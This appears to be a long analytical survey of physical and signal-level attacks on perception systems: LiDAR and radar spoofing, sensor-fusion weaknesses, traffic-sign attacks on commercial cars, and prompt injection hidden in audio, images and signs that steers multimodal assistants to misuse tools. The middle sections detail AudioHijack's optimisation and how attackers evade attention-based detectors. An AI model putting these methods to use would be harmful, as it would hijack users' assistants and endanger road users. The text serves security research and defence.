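Timing variation poses no risk to eyes and doesn't shorten the LiDAR's range, so Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues recommend it for all future models. A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses for each measurement, but eye-safety limits cap the total laser power. With N pulses, each gets 1/N of the power and the range falls to about 1/√N of its original value. Four pulses would therefore cut a 200-metre range to about 100 metres.

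Software could detect an attack that scatters points, since the result looks like random noise and rarely occurs naturally. However, detecting the attack doesn't restore the pedestrian to the sensor data. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the car slow down, but this would partly help an attacker who only wants to disrupt traffic. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) proposes to recover the scene from the full waveform, a record of the light reaching the receiver over time, because the attacked point cloud is nearly random and contains too little information.

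### False signals for radar

Most automotive radar doesn't time separate pulses. It sends a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily and compares it with the reflection. Because the reflection left the radar a moment earlier, its frequency is lower, and the difference gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × frequency difference / (2 × rate of rise)

If a radar's frequency rises by 30 megahertz every microsecond, the reflection from an object 50 metres away differs from the signal being transmitted by 10 megahertz. An attacker who sends a signal that differs by 11 megahertz makes a false object appear at 55 metres. Radar also measures speed from how the reflection changes as an object moves, so a convincing false car needs a believable speed.

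Khan, Islam and Hasan describe how Sun and colleagues used radio signals to make a radar report obstacles that did not exist (*Who Is in Control?*, 2021). The attackers had full knowledge of the system and tested the attack both physically and in a simulation with Apollo. In later work, Hunt and colleagues made real vehicles vanish from radar, and Zhu and colleagues misled radar without a transmitter by using objects wrapped in metal foil.

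### Does combining sensors make attacks impractical?

Sensor fusion combines the readings of several sensors. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before a single model detects objects, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software matches the results. It might treat a LiDAR bounding box and a camera bounding box as the same object if they overlap enough.

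With late fusion, whether an attacker has to fool every sensor depends on what the car does when its detectors disagree. If the car brakes only for objects that both the camera and the LiDAR report, an attacker has to fool both to create a false pedestrian but only one sensor to hide a real one. If it brakes for anything that either sensor reports, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but can stop the car with a false one on the LiDAR alone. Under each rule, the usual argument that an attacker would have to fool every sensor at once holds for only one of the two attacks.

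Early fusion has no such explicit rule, because the model learns how much weight to give each sensor. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces attacks from the sensor to the crash. In its account, LiDAR spoofing that hides an object leads to a collision only if LiDAR dominates the fusion and the attack is sustained at close range. A car that gave more weight to its camera might avoid the collision but would be more exposed to printed patches.

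Some sensor combinations seem to help. A vehicle can also use LiDAR to locate itself by matching each scan to earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) misled this process with moving false points, even in cities and indoors, where older attacks often failed. They also report that comparing the LiDAR estimate with data from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, exposed the attack and reduced the position error. A laser aimed at the LiDAR doesn't affect an inertial sensor, so an attacker would have to fool that sensor another way or keep the false movement small.

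Cameras and LiDAR are easier to mislead together because they observe the same objects. Hallyburton and colleagues showed this in 2022 with "frustum attacks", which spoof only the LiDAR. A single camera shows a car's direction much better than its distance, so false LiDAR points anywhere along that line of sight can agree with the picture. If a real car is 40 metres ahead, points at 15 metres may look like the same car, much closer. In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2024), Cheng and colleagues attacked fusion models through the camera alone.

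An attacker can also use one object against several sensors. According to Khan, Islam and Hasan, objects made by Zhu and colleagues in 2024 interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar simultaneously and got past the checks that compare the sensors' readings. An object's shape affects the LiDAR, its surface pattern affects the camera and its reflective material affects the radar. The attacker doesn't have to synchronise anything, because all the sensors detect the object at the same time.

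Fusion therefore does not make attacks impractical in general, but these studies don't establish how well the fusion in current commercial cars would resist them. Zhu and colleagues had full knowledge of the system they attacked, while manufacturers rarely publish their fusion software. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues call fusion far from sufficient as a defence, but they did not test it, and the vehicle they crashed detected obstacles with LiDAR alone.

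There is little published evidence to settle the matter. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and sorted the attacks into 20 methods. By the sensors they list, 17 studies concern cameras, 17 LiDAR, seven radar and seven fusion. Several of the fusion studies attack just one sensor. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests, and fewer cover varied weather or light. Many researchers who successfully attack a single sensor recommend fusion without testing whether it would have stopped their attack.

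Khan, Islam and Hasan simulated a combined attack with infrared light on the camera and false points on the LiDAR. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and added a matching cluster of points. The model reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. The simulation left out the camera's infrared filter, how the light weakens with distance and how hard it is to place LiDAR points precisely. More fundamentally, the model was PointPillars, which the same paper lists among detectors that use LiDAR data alone. Unless the researchers had modified it, the picture of the pedestrian had no influence on the result.

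## Hidden instructions to models that hear, see and act

In the systems described so far, a model turns a signal into a word, a label or a distance, and ordinary code decides what to do with that output. Some newer assistants use one language model for both steps. It receives a recording or picture with the user's request, writes an answer, and may send an email or download a file. An attacker who controls only the recording can therefore try to choose what the assistant does, even if the user typed the request.

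### One sequence for sound, pictures and text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. It then predicts the next token from the whole sequence, adds that token to the end and repeats.

Early voice assistants built on language models transcribed speech first and passed on only the text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, explain that this loses acoustic information and causes delay, so newer audio-language models take in the sound directly. An encoder turns the sound into features. In "continuous" models, a small network called an adapter converts these features into the same kind of number lists as text embeddings. "Discrete" models replace each feature with the nearest entry in a fixed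 codebook and treat that entry as an extra word in the vocabulary. Both kinds of model place sound and text in the same sequence.

Vision-language models treat pictures in much the same way. A model that cuts a 448 × 448 pixel picture into 14 × 14 pixel patches gets 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, and each can become an entry in the sequence alongside the words of the request.

Suppose a user uploads a recording of a meeting and types "Summarise this". The model receives a single sequence containing the developer's instructions, the recording and the user's request. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to obey only some parts, but the model must learn the distinction from examples. Next-token prediction itself does not prevent the recording from influencing the answer as an instruction would. In a voice chat the parts are even harder to separate, because the spoken request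 and the sound it refers to may arrive together.

Hidden instructions can do more harm when a model has tools, because without tools a manipulated answer does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. The developer gives the model a list of tools and a format for using them. For example, when the model writes the name of an email tool, an address and a message in that format, a separate program sends the email.

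### A third party's instruction

Much of the research on attacks against these models studies jailbreaks, in which users try to get past the model's refusals. The user controls the entire input and has nobody to hide it from. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) point out that the forbidden content usually reaches only the person who asked for it, so the wider harm is debatable.

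With indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls the recording but not the user's request, doesn't know what that request will be, and has to keep the user from noticing. The resulting answer may break none of the model's safety rules, since an action like sending an email is normal for an assistant. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives little protection.

The crudest injection is a recording of someone speaking the instruction. It requires no access to the model, but it works only on models that follow spoken instructions, and anyone who plays the recording can hear the instruction. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues tested five leading models in four injection scenarios and found significant differences between the models.

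In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues hid an attacker's instruction in perturbed sounds. According to Chen and colleagues, these sounds made a model write the instruction into its own answer, which influenced the rest of the conversation. The study covered only a few cases on two models, and people could perceive the perturbations.

### How AudioHijack works

Chen's group (not the one behind FakeBob) developed this idea into an attack called AudioHijack. The attacker has the model's parameters and can alter a recording that the user will later give to the assistant, such as a podcast or a song. The attacker might also take part in an online meeting that an assistant is transcribing.

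AudioHijack searches for a change to the recording that makes the model begin its answer with text the attacker has chosen. It doesn't try to make the recording resemble a spoken command. If the answer begins by agreeing to look up the calendar and email it to someone, the model continues from those words and tends to make the matching tool calls. The attack also works on models that don't follow spoken instructions.

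In slightly simplified notation, the attacker solves

minimise E[ L(f(x′, c), y) ] + α · D(x′, r) + β · max(κ − W, 0)

where x′ is the altered recording, c is a user's request and y is the chosen answer. The recording r is the original with natural reverberation added, D measures how far x′ is from it, and W is the share of the model's attention that goes to the recording.

In the first term, E averages over many possible requests. AudioHijack uses expectation over transformation to help a recording work with different users, just as attacks on speech recognisers used it to help recordings work in different rooms. The researchers optimised each recording with 100 typed and spoken requests and tested it with 100 others.

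Discrete models are harder to attack using gradients because they pick the nearest codebook entry. A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero, much as it is for an attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject". AudioHijack keeps the real choice when it runs the model forward, but computes the gradient using a weighted mixture of all the entries, which changes smoothly with the sound.

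The last term in the loss penalizes a recording that gets too little of the model's attention. For each token it writes, the model divides its attention over everything earlier in the sequence, with weights that add up to one. Chen and colleagues noticed that when an attack failed on a new request, the request had drawn attention away from the recording, so they set a minimum share κ of 1.5%. With β set to 50, a share of 1% adds 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 to the loss, and a share above 1.5% adds nothing.

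They tested both techniques on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. Recordings optimised for a single pair of requests worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behaviour the attacker wanted. Optimising them for many requests raised this to at least 77%. The attention term added another 1 to 14 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from the variety of requests.

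### An echo instead of a hiss

Most earlier attacks on audio files add a perturbation to the sound. AudioHijack instead passes each stretch of about 0.2 seconds through a filter that acts like the echo of a small room. The optimisation starts from a measured room echo, adjusts the filters until the model produces the attacker's chosen answer, and penalises results that differ too much from natural reverberation.

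The altered recordings had an average SNR of about 29 to 30 dB, compared with 22 to 27 dB for the better of two methods that added noise. At 29 dB, the perturbation has about 0.1% of the recording's power. However, the researchers measured SNR against the version with natural reverberation, not the original, so the figure leaves out the echo itself, which someone who knew the original might well notice.

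The experiments involved no human subjects, so the claim that users can't perceive the attack is based on SNR and other computed measures of quality. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* goes further than this evidence by calling the audio completely undetectable to the human ear. People seem more likely to hear a slight echo and think nothing of it. That may be enough to hide the attack in a podcast, but a listening test would have to confirm it.

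### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 openly available models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They chose ten target answers that didn't involve tools, including a claim that the audio was empty, a refusal to help, a false fact and a link to a fraudulent website. They tried each combination of model and answer on 100 unseen requests, for 13,000 trials in all. Three other language models judged whether each response showed the intended behaviour.

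Averaged over the models, each kind of behaviour occurred in 84% to 94% of trials. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. It has 1,000 different audio tokens, while the other two discrete models have more than 16,300 each, and the researchers think this gives an attacker too few ways to adjust the input. A small vocabulary is probably a poor defence for other models to adopt, because it also limits what a model can represent about ordinary sound.

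The 13,000 trials appear to come from 130 altered recordings, each tested 100 times, so they are not fully independent. They are strong evidence that one recording can work with many requests, but weaker evidence of how much success depends on the recording an attacker starts with.

Three of the models could use tools, and the table shows how often each carried out the attacker's action with the right details. For the first two actions, the attacker's text was already in the format of a tool call.

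| Action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Download a file | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% comes from the averages of the last and first rows. In the last row, the attacker couldn't write both tool calls in advance because the email had to include whatever the calendar contained. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which accounts for much of its lower rate. Asking for confirmation stopped more attacks than some of the defences the researchers tested, though nobody had designed it as a defence against altered audio.

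An attacker needs only moderate resources. With 20 training requests instead of 100, the attack on Voxtral-Mini still worked at least 64% of the time for every behaviour tested. Longer recordings were harder to attack. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute clip made Gemma-3n, the smallest of the models, respond 97% of the time that it could not hear the audio. For a ten-minute clip the rate fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. The computation took 32 minutes for the short clip and 107 minutes for the long one, on two professional graphics cards.

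### Hosted models and their open relatives

The researchers then sent altered recordings to three models hosted by Microsoft Azure and Mistral. They had computed the alterations using their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, and did not know exactly how the services presented tools to the models.

| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal on Azure | Voxtral-Mini | Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
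| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses to help | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a false fact | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a fraudulent link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are higher than an attacker starting from scratch could expect, because the researchers sent only samples that had already worked on their own copies of the models. On their copy of Voxtral-Mini, tool misuse succeeded in 86% of trials on average. Multiplying that by the 65% in the table gives an overall success rate of about 56%, which is still high for an attacker who sends the service nothing beforehand.

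The attack needs no queries because companies publish models that are identical or closely related to the ones they sell. Anyone can download such a model, compute the gradient locally and use the result on the hosted version. Earlier attackers had to use surrogates that resembled the target only loosely. Keeping a hosted model's parameters private gives little protection if the company has already released a near copy.

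Voxtral-Small is a harder test of this argument. It has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different, much larger language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. The recordings computed on Voxtral-Mini made Voxtral-Small misuse a tool 41% of the time but produce the fraudulent link only 14% of the time, presumably because every character of a link has to be correct. A company that released a small model and kept a larger one private might face similar rates if the two shared an encoder. Chen and colleagues concede that the attack transfers poorly between unrelated model families, and they report no results for the voice modes of ChatGPT or Gemini.

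The researchers informed Microsoft and Mistral and gave them examples of the attack, but report no fix. In a statement to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Futurism, Microsoft said that the study tested direct interactions with the model itself and that developers can add layers of protection to their applications. Mistral did not respond to the magazine. Microsoft's description of the test is fair, since the researchers defined the tools themselves and no real calendars were at risk. But its reply leaves the problem to developers, who can add a confirmation step but can't retrain the model.

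### Attacking the encoder alone

The shared encoder is itself a useful target. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, computed a perturbation without using the language model. They generated a synthetic voice saying the target phrase, ran it through the encoder and recorded the features. They searched for a single perturbation that would make the encoder produce nearly the same features when added to almost any speech. The loss compares the two sets of features frame by frame using cosine similarity.

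AudioHijack's developers had rejected a similar approach, arguing that it is hard to push a recording towards a written instruction because sound and text occupy different regions of the embedding space. Ziv and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing sound with sound.

The researchers tested the attack on Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba that uses the Whisper-large-v3 encoder. They optimised each perturbation on audiobook recordings and applied it to 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections, which included different accents and single spoken words. On average, the model's transcription exactly matched "Unlock the door" for 92.6% of recordings and "I will delete your data" for 91.5%. The rate for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" was 72.8%, even though close spellings of the name also counted. Random noise held to the same limit as the perturbations never produced any of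 the phrases.

Compared with an attack that used the whole model, this one needed about half the memory and ran 3.7 times as fast. Its perturbation can also be reused, a great advantage over AudioHijack, which has to process each recording separately. But the perturbation is probably easier to hear. Each sample could change by up to 0.02 on a scale where the loudest possible sound is 1. If speech has an average level of 0.05 and the perturbation stays close to that limit throughout, the SNR is only about 8 dB. Ziv and colleagues call the distortion minimal, but they support this with a picture of the sound's frequencies rather than a test with listeners.

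The attacker also has to know which encoder the target uses. Ziv and colleagues argue that many private systems probably reuse open encoders such as Whisper's, so one perturbation could threaten several products. They tested only Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder is publicly known. The Voxtral-Small results give this argument some support, but those recordings were optimised using a complete model from the same family. A company that had retrained its copy of Whisper might be harder to attack, and an outsider would struggle to find out whether it had.

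### Sound in the room

Sadasivan and colleagues also attacked Qwen2-Audio, using the complete model and noise that contained no speech. They chose three phrases for the model to output: the wake phrase alone, a command to delete calendar events and a command to send money. For each phrase, they tried noises lasting two or four seconds at two volumes. The model produced ten outputs for each of the 12 combinations, and all of them matched the chosen phrase exactly.

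These results are less alarming than they sound. The model wrote "send money", but no money could move because no payment tool was connected. The researchers acknowledge that they left out real wake-word detectors and password checks. The noise was also the only input, so it didn't have to compete with a user's request, as the AudioHijack attack does.

A second attack added noise to users' speech to spoil the transcription. At the lower loudness, the word error rate was 28%, not much higher than the 21% for random noise of similar strength.

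To prepare both attacks for playback through a loudspeaker, the researchers shifted the sound in time, added random noise and masked parts of its spectrum during optimisation. They report that the attacks also worked through the air. The study is important despite its simple targets because it shows that sound in a room can steer at least one audio-language model. However, that model, Qwen2-Audio, dates from 2024, and the attackers had access to its parameters.

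Chen and colleagues report testing AudioHijack only on recordings supplied as files, not through a loudspeaker, on a phone or on a smart speaker. A real room would add its own echo to the computed one, which could disrupt the attack. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* claims that the team also injected audio into a live voice chat, but the paper describes no such experiment. The popular scenario of a background video taking over a smart speaker is therefore untested for this attack. An assistant that summarises an uploaded podcast is a more realistic target.

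### Detecting AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues tested several defences on Voxtral-Mini. Warning the model about injected instructions, with examples, lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most behaviours. Asking the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. The check worked better on openly malicious answers but missed nearly all false refusals, presumably because "I can't help with that" looks like a normal response to a request.

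Filtering, resampling or otherwise altering the audio also separated attacked recordings from clean ones only slightly better than chance, and the echo survives changes that might remove a faint hiss.

Attention was the most useful clue because the attack is designed to increase it. A simple classifier that compared the attention given to the recording with the attention given to the request caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, about 2% of the clean ones set off an alarm. At that rate, a service that processed 10,000 clean recordings a day would get about 190 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attacks.

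When an adaptive attacker lowered the minimum attention from 1.5% to 1%, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Using the detector requires access to the model's attention weights, so the company that runs the model would have to provide it, rather than a developer who builds an app on the model.

### Pictures, screens and signs

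An attacker using images may not need a perturbation, because many vision-language models can read text in images. Sadasivan and colleagues cite FigStep, a jailbreak in which the user puts a forbidden request into a picture as text. A third party can likewise place an instruction in a photograph or document that the user asks the model to describe. Large, clear text would alert the user, so the attacker has to make it faint or small, or make it appear only after the user has looked.

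Attackers can hide an instruction in a picture by exploiting how it is resized. Services often shrink large pictures before passing them to a model. If the software keeps only every fourth pixel in each direction, the model receives one pixel in 16. Changes to those pixels could dominate the small picture while remaining hard to see in the large one. Most software averages neighbouring pixels, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, only a good idea of how the service resizes pictures. Showing the user the reduced picture would reveal the instruction, provided the user looks at it.

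A computed perturbation can also exploit a shared image encoder. Li and colleagues list AnyAttack, a 2025 method that alters pictures to mislead CLIP, an openly released encoder. They warn that a weakness in such an encoder can affect every vision-language model and robot built on it. As with Whisper's encoder, the attack works on a product only if its version of the encoder is close enough to the public one.

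Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. An attacker could place a manipulated image in an advert or social media post, and the agent would capture it in a screenshot if the user's task led to that page. The attacker controls only that part of the screen, and the image has to work with different window sizes, surrounding text and tasks. This is similar to computing a pattern for spectacle frames to fool face recognition. The agent could then click a button that the user never asked it to press, and its next screenshot would show the page that the click opened.

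A written sign could redirect a robot that understands language, for example by telling a delivery robot to use another entrance. Unlike a sticker that makes a detector misread a stop sign, this attack works only if the robot reads the sign correctly, so better recognition would make it more reliable. Programming robots to ignore all writing would not solve the problem, because they need to obey real notices about wet floors and closed corridors. The robot would have to judge whether the person who put up the sign had the authority to direct it, which people also get wrong.

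Li and colleagues describe how an error in perception can spread through a robot's reasoning and planning to its movements. If the robot also has a memory, corrupted information stored there can make it repeat the unsafe behaviour. Someone would then have to find and delete that information as well as take down the sign that caused the error.

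## What happened when attacks were tried on products

Researchers usually measure an attack on a model one input at a time. The attack achieves model-level success if, for example, a transcript comes out wrong or a detector misses a sign in one video frame. System-level success means that the whole product does something different, such as sending a message or driving past a stop line, so the attack has to get through everything that surrounds the model. Two studies tried published attacks on commercial products, one on voice assistants and one on cars, and most of the attacks failed in both studies.

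### Five voice assistants in 2023

In December 2023, Wang, Yan and colleagues reported tests on Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa, Samsung's Bixby and Microsoft's Cortana. They played the attacks through a JBL Charge 4, an ordinary portable loudspeaker, and also sent audio files to the speech-to-text services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The table gives successes out of ten, with results for files in the first three columns of figures and results for sound played aloud in the other five.

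| Attack | Google service | Amazon service | Microsoft service | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled commands, 2016 method | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Short stretches reversed | 9 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Phase changed at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computed on DeepSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
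| SMACK | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Devil's Whisper, which hides a command in music, shows the sharpest drop in success. Every file worked on two of the cloud services, but none worked on any assistant when played aloud. To find out why, the researchers mixed an ordinary spoken command into the same music at the same power and played it. Speech recognition got all of these right, so neither the music nor the room was drowning out the words. The researchers suspect that the assistants' preprocessing removes the perturbation. It's also possible that Google Home doesn't run the same recogniser that Google sells as a cloud service. Recording the played music and submitting the recording to the cloud service would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers describe no such test.

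SMACK, which changes the rhythm and melody of a clear voice, held up best when played aloud in a room. Samples made for Google's service even worked on Siri three times. But SMACK can only produce a transcript that sounds much like the original sentence. One sample turned "typhoon is coming" into "an iPhone is coming", and Bixby corrected the result back to something sensible. To get a front door unlocked, an attacker would have to start with a sentence that already sounds like a request to unlock it.

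The cloud services transcribed most of the garbled commands but none of the garbled wake words, without which the assistant would not be listening for a command. The clips that the services understood may not have been well hidden either. On a computed intelligibility scale from 0 to 1, the 2016 commands averaged 0.57 and the reversed ones 0.42. The clips with random phase changes scored 0.06, and no system recognised any of them. Machines and people seem to have had trouble with roughly the same clips, which leaves few that an attacker could use, since the attack needs clips that machines understand and people don't. The main exception was Microsoft's service, which still transcribed six of ten clips that were both reversed in short stretches and sped up.

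### Imitating the owner

FakeBob, an attack that makes speaker verification systems mistake one speaker for another, succeeded with all ten samples on each of the two older models it was computed on. Those samples were audio files with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 dB. For playback, Wang, Yan and colleagues raised the perturbation until it was about as powerful as the voice. None of the samples then passed SpeechBrain, an open verification model, or the speaker checks on Google's assistant, Siri and Bixby.

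Another test suggests that speaker recognition may have had little to do with these failures. The researchers replayed the owner's genuine wake phrase over white noise. At an SNR of 5 dB, Google's assistant still responded to 70% of the phrases, Siri to 20% and Bixby to none. FakeBob's samples were noisier, at about 0 dB, so Siri and Bixby would probably have ignored the owner too at that level. As with the noise check on Microsoft's Azure service, rejecting noisy speech may have been enough to block the attack.

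Cloned voices did better. The researchers recorded ten volunteers and cloned their voices with two open voice-conversion models and two commercial services, Resemble AI and PlayHT. Every method got past SpeechBrain at its default threshold. Clones made from a short sample never worked against Siri or Bixby. The best clones, which needed more than 20 recordings of set sentences, still failed at least half the time. The researchers think a check built around one wake phrase also learns how the owner says it, which a clone may not reproduce.

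A success rate of up to half is a concern if the attacker can try again, though collecting so many recordings of a stranger would be difficult. Alexa didn't check the speaker's voice at all before activating.

The study also searched for nonsense phrases that wake an assistant by mistake. The best three for each device woke it 70% to 100% of the time in a standard male voice. But one was "hey sirr e", which a person in the room would probably also hear as "Hey Siri".

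### Later tests on assistants

None of these assistants ran on a large language model when they were tested. Repeating the tests on their successors would resolve much of the uncertainty, but the closest later studies measured something else.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes AudioShield, a program that protects speakers from automated eavesdropping by making transcripts of their speech inaccurate. Its developers computed the perturbation on DeepSpeech2, an older open speech recogniser, and played ten altered clips from a laptop to each of three assistants. A clip counted as a success if the assistant got more than half of the characters wrong.

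| Distance | Google Assistant | Alexa | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 cm | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 cm | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The developers played each clip three times and kept the best result. If the plays were independent, 8 successes out of 10 would mean a success rate of only about 42% per play. The table also has no row for unaltered speech, so the room may have caused some of the errors. Still, the results show that a perturbation from an outdated surrogate can disrupt a current assistant when played over the air, if the attacker doesn't need to cause a specific error.

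Siri acted on few of the hidden commands in 2023 but was the easiest of the three assistants to disrupt in 2025. These results are compatible because a recogniser that handles distorted speech poorly tends to miss hidden commands and is also easy to disrupt.

In tests of attacks meant to make a model produce an output the attacker chose, Chen and colleagues sent AudioHijack's files to hosted models, not to consumer assistants. Sadasivan and colleagues played their noise aloud from an HP Chromebook, but they then gave a recording of it to the Qwen2-Audio model on its own, without an assistant.

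### Four cars and thirty combinations

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which Wang, Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, is the broadest test of sign attacks on commercial cars. The researchers tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the makers not to reveal which result belongs to which car.

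The researchers chose the three published attacks that had hidden a physical sign from models other than the one used to compute them: RP2, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, and the one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None of the inventors had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks and checked them against the original results, which they roughly matched or beat. The researchers computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

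One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both. These five pairs of car and sign, with three attacks and two surrogates, gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. RP2 worked only when computed on Faster R-CNN, and the attack by Zhao and colleagues worked only when computed on YOLO v5.

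The earlier transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. The attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2 fooled one car every time, despite having the lowest rate, 18.9%.

The average also understates the risk to that one car, because an attacker who owns the same model can test all six versions in private and use the one that works. Wang, Xie and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars but report no fix.

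They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because they count every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they didn't test, and assume that a brand's models all recognise signs in the same way.

### How sign memory changes the odds

The researchers suspected that part of the gap came from the way cars store signs. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, took it away and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds of the last detection, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

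Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. If h is the chance of hiding the sign at each moment, a is the chance of creating a false one, and there are m independent moments, then

system-level hiding = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

system-level appearing = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

The number of moments is m = d / (v · t), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. A car travelling at 12 metres per second that can detect a sign from 30 metres and store it in a quarter of a second has ten moments. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in all ten 35% of the time. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once 65% of the time.

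Real attacks work better at some distances than others, and a hiding attack can fail because of one stretch where it works poorly. With full access to YOLO v2, RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, for an average of 56.8%. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the formula with a range of speeds and storage times and calculated a system-level rate of 6.6% for RP2. The hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues fell from an average of 87.1% to a system-level rate of 45.1%, while the same group's appearing attack reached 87.6% at the system level, even though it had fooled far fewer individual frames.

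Memory also affects which improvements to an attack are worth making. Adding Zhao and colleagues' nested pattern to RP2's false signs raised the share of fooled frames by 22 percentage points, but raised the system-level success rate only from 98.2% to 100%. These figures are calculations for open detectors with an assumed memory, not measurements from a car.

Memory is a less convincing explanation of the car park results. The one car without it resisted every attack, and both successes were against a car that has it, so at least part of the gap must come from attacks simply failing to transfer. The memory formula also suggests that the tests favoured the cars. If an approach at 35 mph gives the car five chances to store the sign, one at 5 mph gives it 35 chances. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would succeed in 59% of the fast approaches and 2.5% of the slow ones.

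Wang, Xie and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the cars. The formula predicts that false signs should do better, and a later experiment fits that prediction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used a text-to-image model to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that a detector takes for a sign. They report 97% success against the sign recognition of two production cars from leading brands, with two types of sign. In simulation, the patterns caused a self-driving car to make an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while earlier attacks never did.

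Ma and colleagues also ran a user study to check whether people could tell what the patterns were meant to be. In it, 68% of participants mistook patterns from an earlier text-to-image method for real traffic signs. Such a pattern is a fake sign that would fool drivers as well as the car.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

If a car fails to display a stop sign, a driver who sees the sign will still stop, so the failure is more serious when software does the driving. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether existing attacks would make a self-driving car run a stop sign. They put printed signs beside a road, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then used these rates in a driving simulator, where software from Apollo and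 OpenPilot planned the route and controlled the car.

None of the five attacks tested caused a violation in ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph, even though RP2 had a model-level success rate of 71.2% against YOLO v2.

That figure is an average over the whole 45 metres, and YOLO v2 never detected even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. The reported detection rates imply that it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time over the same distance, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

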